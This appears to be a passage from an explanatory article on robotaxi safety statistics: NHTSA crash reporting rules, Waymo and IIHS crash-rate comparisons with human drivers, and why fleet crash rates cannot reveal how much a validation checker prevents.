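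Under these rules, a company may not have to report a minor rear-end collision after a false intervention. For example, if a driverless car brakes for no reason and the car behind hits it and does $800 of damage to it, the company has to report the crash only if one of the more serious conditions applies. The order can also cover a crash in which the automated car touches no other vehicle. If its false braking makes another driver swerve into a third car, the automated car counts as involved because its braking contributed.

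In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), NHTSA decided to keep the order in its current form. Commenters had proposed additions, but NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses and successful interventions because these would increase the burden on companies. It also declined to require mileage, saying the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies. NHTSA can request such data in an investigation. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

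The number of reports is a poor safety performance indicator because a rate cannot be calculated from it without mileage, and because the higher reporting threshold introduced in June 2025 can reduce the count even if driving has not become safer. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) quotes IIHS president David Harkey as saying that the current data system is not good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

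### Crash rates of a driverless fleet

Waymo publishes its mileage, so researchers can calculate crash rates for its robotaxis. The latest peer-reviewed comparison covers 127 million miles (204 million km) without a human driver. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues calculated crash rates for human drivers where Waymo operates around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They combined county crash and mileage data with detailed traffic volumes from the data company Inrix to break the rates down by area, time of day and day of the week.

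*Waymo research* (Awan, 2026) reports 359 fewer injury crashes than matched human rates predict, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault. The hours between 8 pm and 4 am account for 189 of that difference. Matching by time of day matters because people drive only about 1.5% of their miles between midnight and 4 am, when their crash rate is several times the average. If a fleet drives 6% of its miles in those hours, and the human crash rate during them is four times the rate at other times, the correct benchmark is about 13% higher than the human average.

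An earlier peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into eleven types. According to ScienceBlog's *Waymo Study Shows 96% Crash Reduction at Intersections*, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% lower than the human benchmark, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%.

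Waymo's own figures now extend to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. The crash counts below follow from its published differences and percentages. The intervals come from the exact Poisson method and treat the human rate as known:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
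| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

These intervals cover only chance variation in Waymo's crashes. The injury comparison also depends on how many human crashes go unreported, which Waymo corrects for by assuming that police records miss 32% of injury crashes. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%.

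The IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues handles reporting differences in another way. They started with 977 separate incidents between 2021 and 2024 and kept the 736 that were real crashes on public roads with the automation active. They judged 22% of these to be serious enough, or possibly serious enough, for a police report, then compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 and 4.06 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles. These figures imply about 64 Waymo crashes and a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 76% for the reduction, which does not account for errors in judging the reports.

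Rear-end crashes can be a sign of false interventions, because a car that often brakes without reason should be hit from behind more often. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often than human drivers were, and ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often. The smaller reduction in being hit from behind could reflect some unnecessary braking, but a car can also do little about an inattentive driver behind it.

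Other companies do not publish enough mileage data to calculate such rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data and covers every company that reports under the US order. The mix can mislead when the overall crash rate changes. In Waymo's figures, rear-end collisions make up about half of its injury crashes, compared with a sixth for human drivers. Waymo's rate of these collisions is still 48% lower than the human rate, and their share is larger only because other types have fallen more.

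### Why crash rates cannot isolate the checker

A crash rate measures everything that affects the fleet's safety, including the network, the checker, the sensors, the maps, remote assistance, maintenance and the choice of roads. Two very different designs can have the same rate:

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands from the network | 1 per 10,000 km | 1 per 10 million km |
| Share that the checker stops | 99.9% | No checker |
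| Dangerous commands that the car carries out | 1 per 10 million km | 1 per 10 million km |

If dangerous commands lead to crashes equally often in both fleets, crash statistics cannot distinguish the two fleets. But if the checker failed, fleet A would become 1,000 times more dangerous, while fleet B would be unaffected. Waymo's low crash rate therefore cannot show whether its validation layer stops thousands of dangerous trajectories or almost none.

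Critics cited by Infobae argue that comparing cars full of modern sensors with the average human-driven car, which may be old and have a distracted driver, mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. If they are right, a relatively simple safety function could account for much of the benefit. Comparing them with human drivers in new cars that have emergency braking would test this better, but it would still not separate the effect of Waymo's network from that of its validation layer.

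Engineers can estimate how many crashes the checker prevents by logging every intervention and replaying the rejected commands in a simulator. Switching the checker off in half of the fleet would be a more direct test, but it would expose people to the danger that the checker is there to prevent. If replaying 1,000 interventions produces 50 simulated crashes without the checker and none with it, the checker prevented roughly 50 crashes, provided that the simulated road users behave realistically. Engineers would also have to subtract any crashes that false interventions caused.
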